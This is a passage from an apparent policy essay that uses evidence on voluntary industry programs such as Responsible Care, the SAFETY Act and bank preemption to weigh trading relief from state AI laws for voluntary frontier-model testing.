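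Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to deal with that problem by accounting for which companies chose to join. Their result was even less favorable, with membership estimated to raise a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the program.

The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69%. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its workers, while other people bear most of the harm from pollution. A voluntary code may work well when it helps companies do something already in their interest.

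A program's design also affects which companies join. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade association programs and found that dirtier companies tended to join those that did not explicitly punish bad conduct. The chemical association later strengthened Responsible Care and, in the 2000s, began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. King and Lenox's findings cover Responsible Care's first decade, so they do not necessarily apply to the current version.

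The accident results suggest that voluntary AI testing may be quite good at finding problems that would embarrass or endanger the developer, such as a flaw that lets criminals take over customers' accounts. It is likely to work less well when a fix is expensive for the developer and mostly benefits strangers. A safeguard against a rare pathogen attack could be one such fix, particularly if the developer is protected from lawsuits.

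### What carries over to AI testing

The tradition OpenAI invokes exists only in a loose sense. Congress has protected companies that cooperate with federal agencies, but neither the SAFETY Act nor the 2015 cybersecurity act exempts them from state safety rules. National banks were exempt from such rules, but the OCC could inspect them without their consent. None of the four programs exempted companies from state safety regulation in return for information they volunteered and could stop providing at any time. A closer precedent may exist elsewhere in American law.

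Some parts of these programs would suit AI testing well, especially the cyber act's legal protection for sharing information. Congress could bar lawsuits over a developer's decision to give CAISI a model, keep trade secrets out of public records, and let developers compare dangerous test results without violating antitrust law. This would address some of the risks of cooperating, and states could still enforce their frontier laws.

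That protection might be too small to persuade companies to undergo the most demanding tests. A company can send a server's address automatically at almost no cost, but a thorough model evaluation is expensive. Supporters of the exchange could fairly argue that companies should get more in return for testing. The SAFETY Act offers a larger reward, but it also has conditions that OpenAI's 2025 offer lacked.

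One of those conditions is insurance. A developer with a liability cap would have to carry enough to pay at least some of its victims, although insurers might refuse to cover the largest catastrophes at a reasonable price. Another is that the protection applies to a particular product. A scanner may stay much the same for five years, but protection for an AI model would have to account for retraining.

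DHS also considers whether a product would stay off the market without protection. If Congress told CAISI to consider whether a developer would decline testing without relief, the leading developers would have a weak case, because at least five of them signed agreements without any. A company that had refused to take part would have a stronger case, but Congress might not want to reward refusal, since other developers could then hold back in the hope of a better deal.

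The purpose of the SAFETY Act is harder to apply to frontier models. Congress limited liability to get more scanners and guards in place against terrorist attacks by others. A frontier model can help defend against attacks, but it can also help carry them out. The argument for a liability cap is therefore stronger for an AI product built to find and fix software flaws than for a general-purpose model. A company might already be able to seek SAFETY Act protection for such a product if it designed the product to prevent terrorism.

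The banking case has a different limit, which is that the effects of preemption are easier to measure in lending than in AI. Researchers could measure them in lending because banks make millions of loans and many borrowers default within a few years. AI catastrophes are, so far, rare or hypothetical. If relief from state law made a disaster somewhat more likely, years might pass without any visible change, and Congress could wrongly conclude that the policy was working.

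Smaller incidents could provide earlier evidence, but only if developers have to report them. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care because the law made every large plant disclose its emissions, including plants whose owners had joined the program. If joining had excused companies from disclosure, nobody outside the industry could have compared members with nonmembers. An AI law that exempted developers from state incident reporting in exchange for voluntary testing would remove the data needed to find out whether the testing worked.
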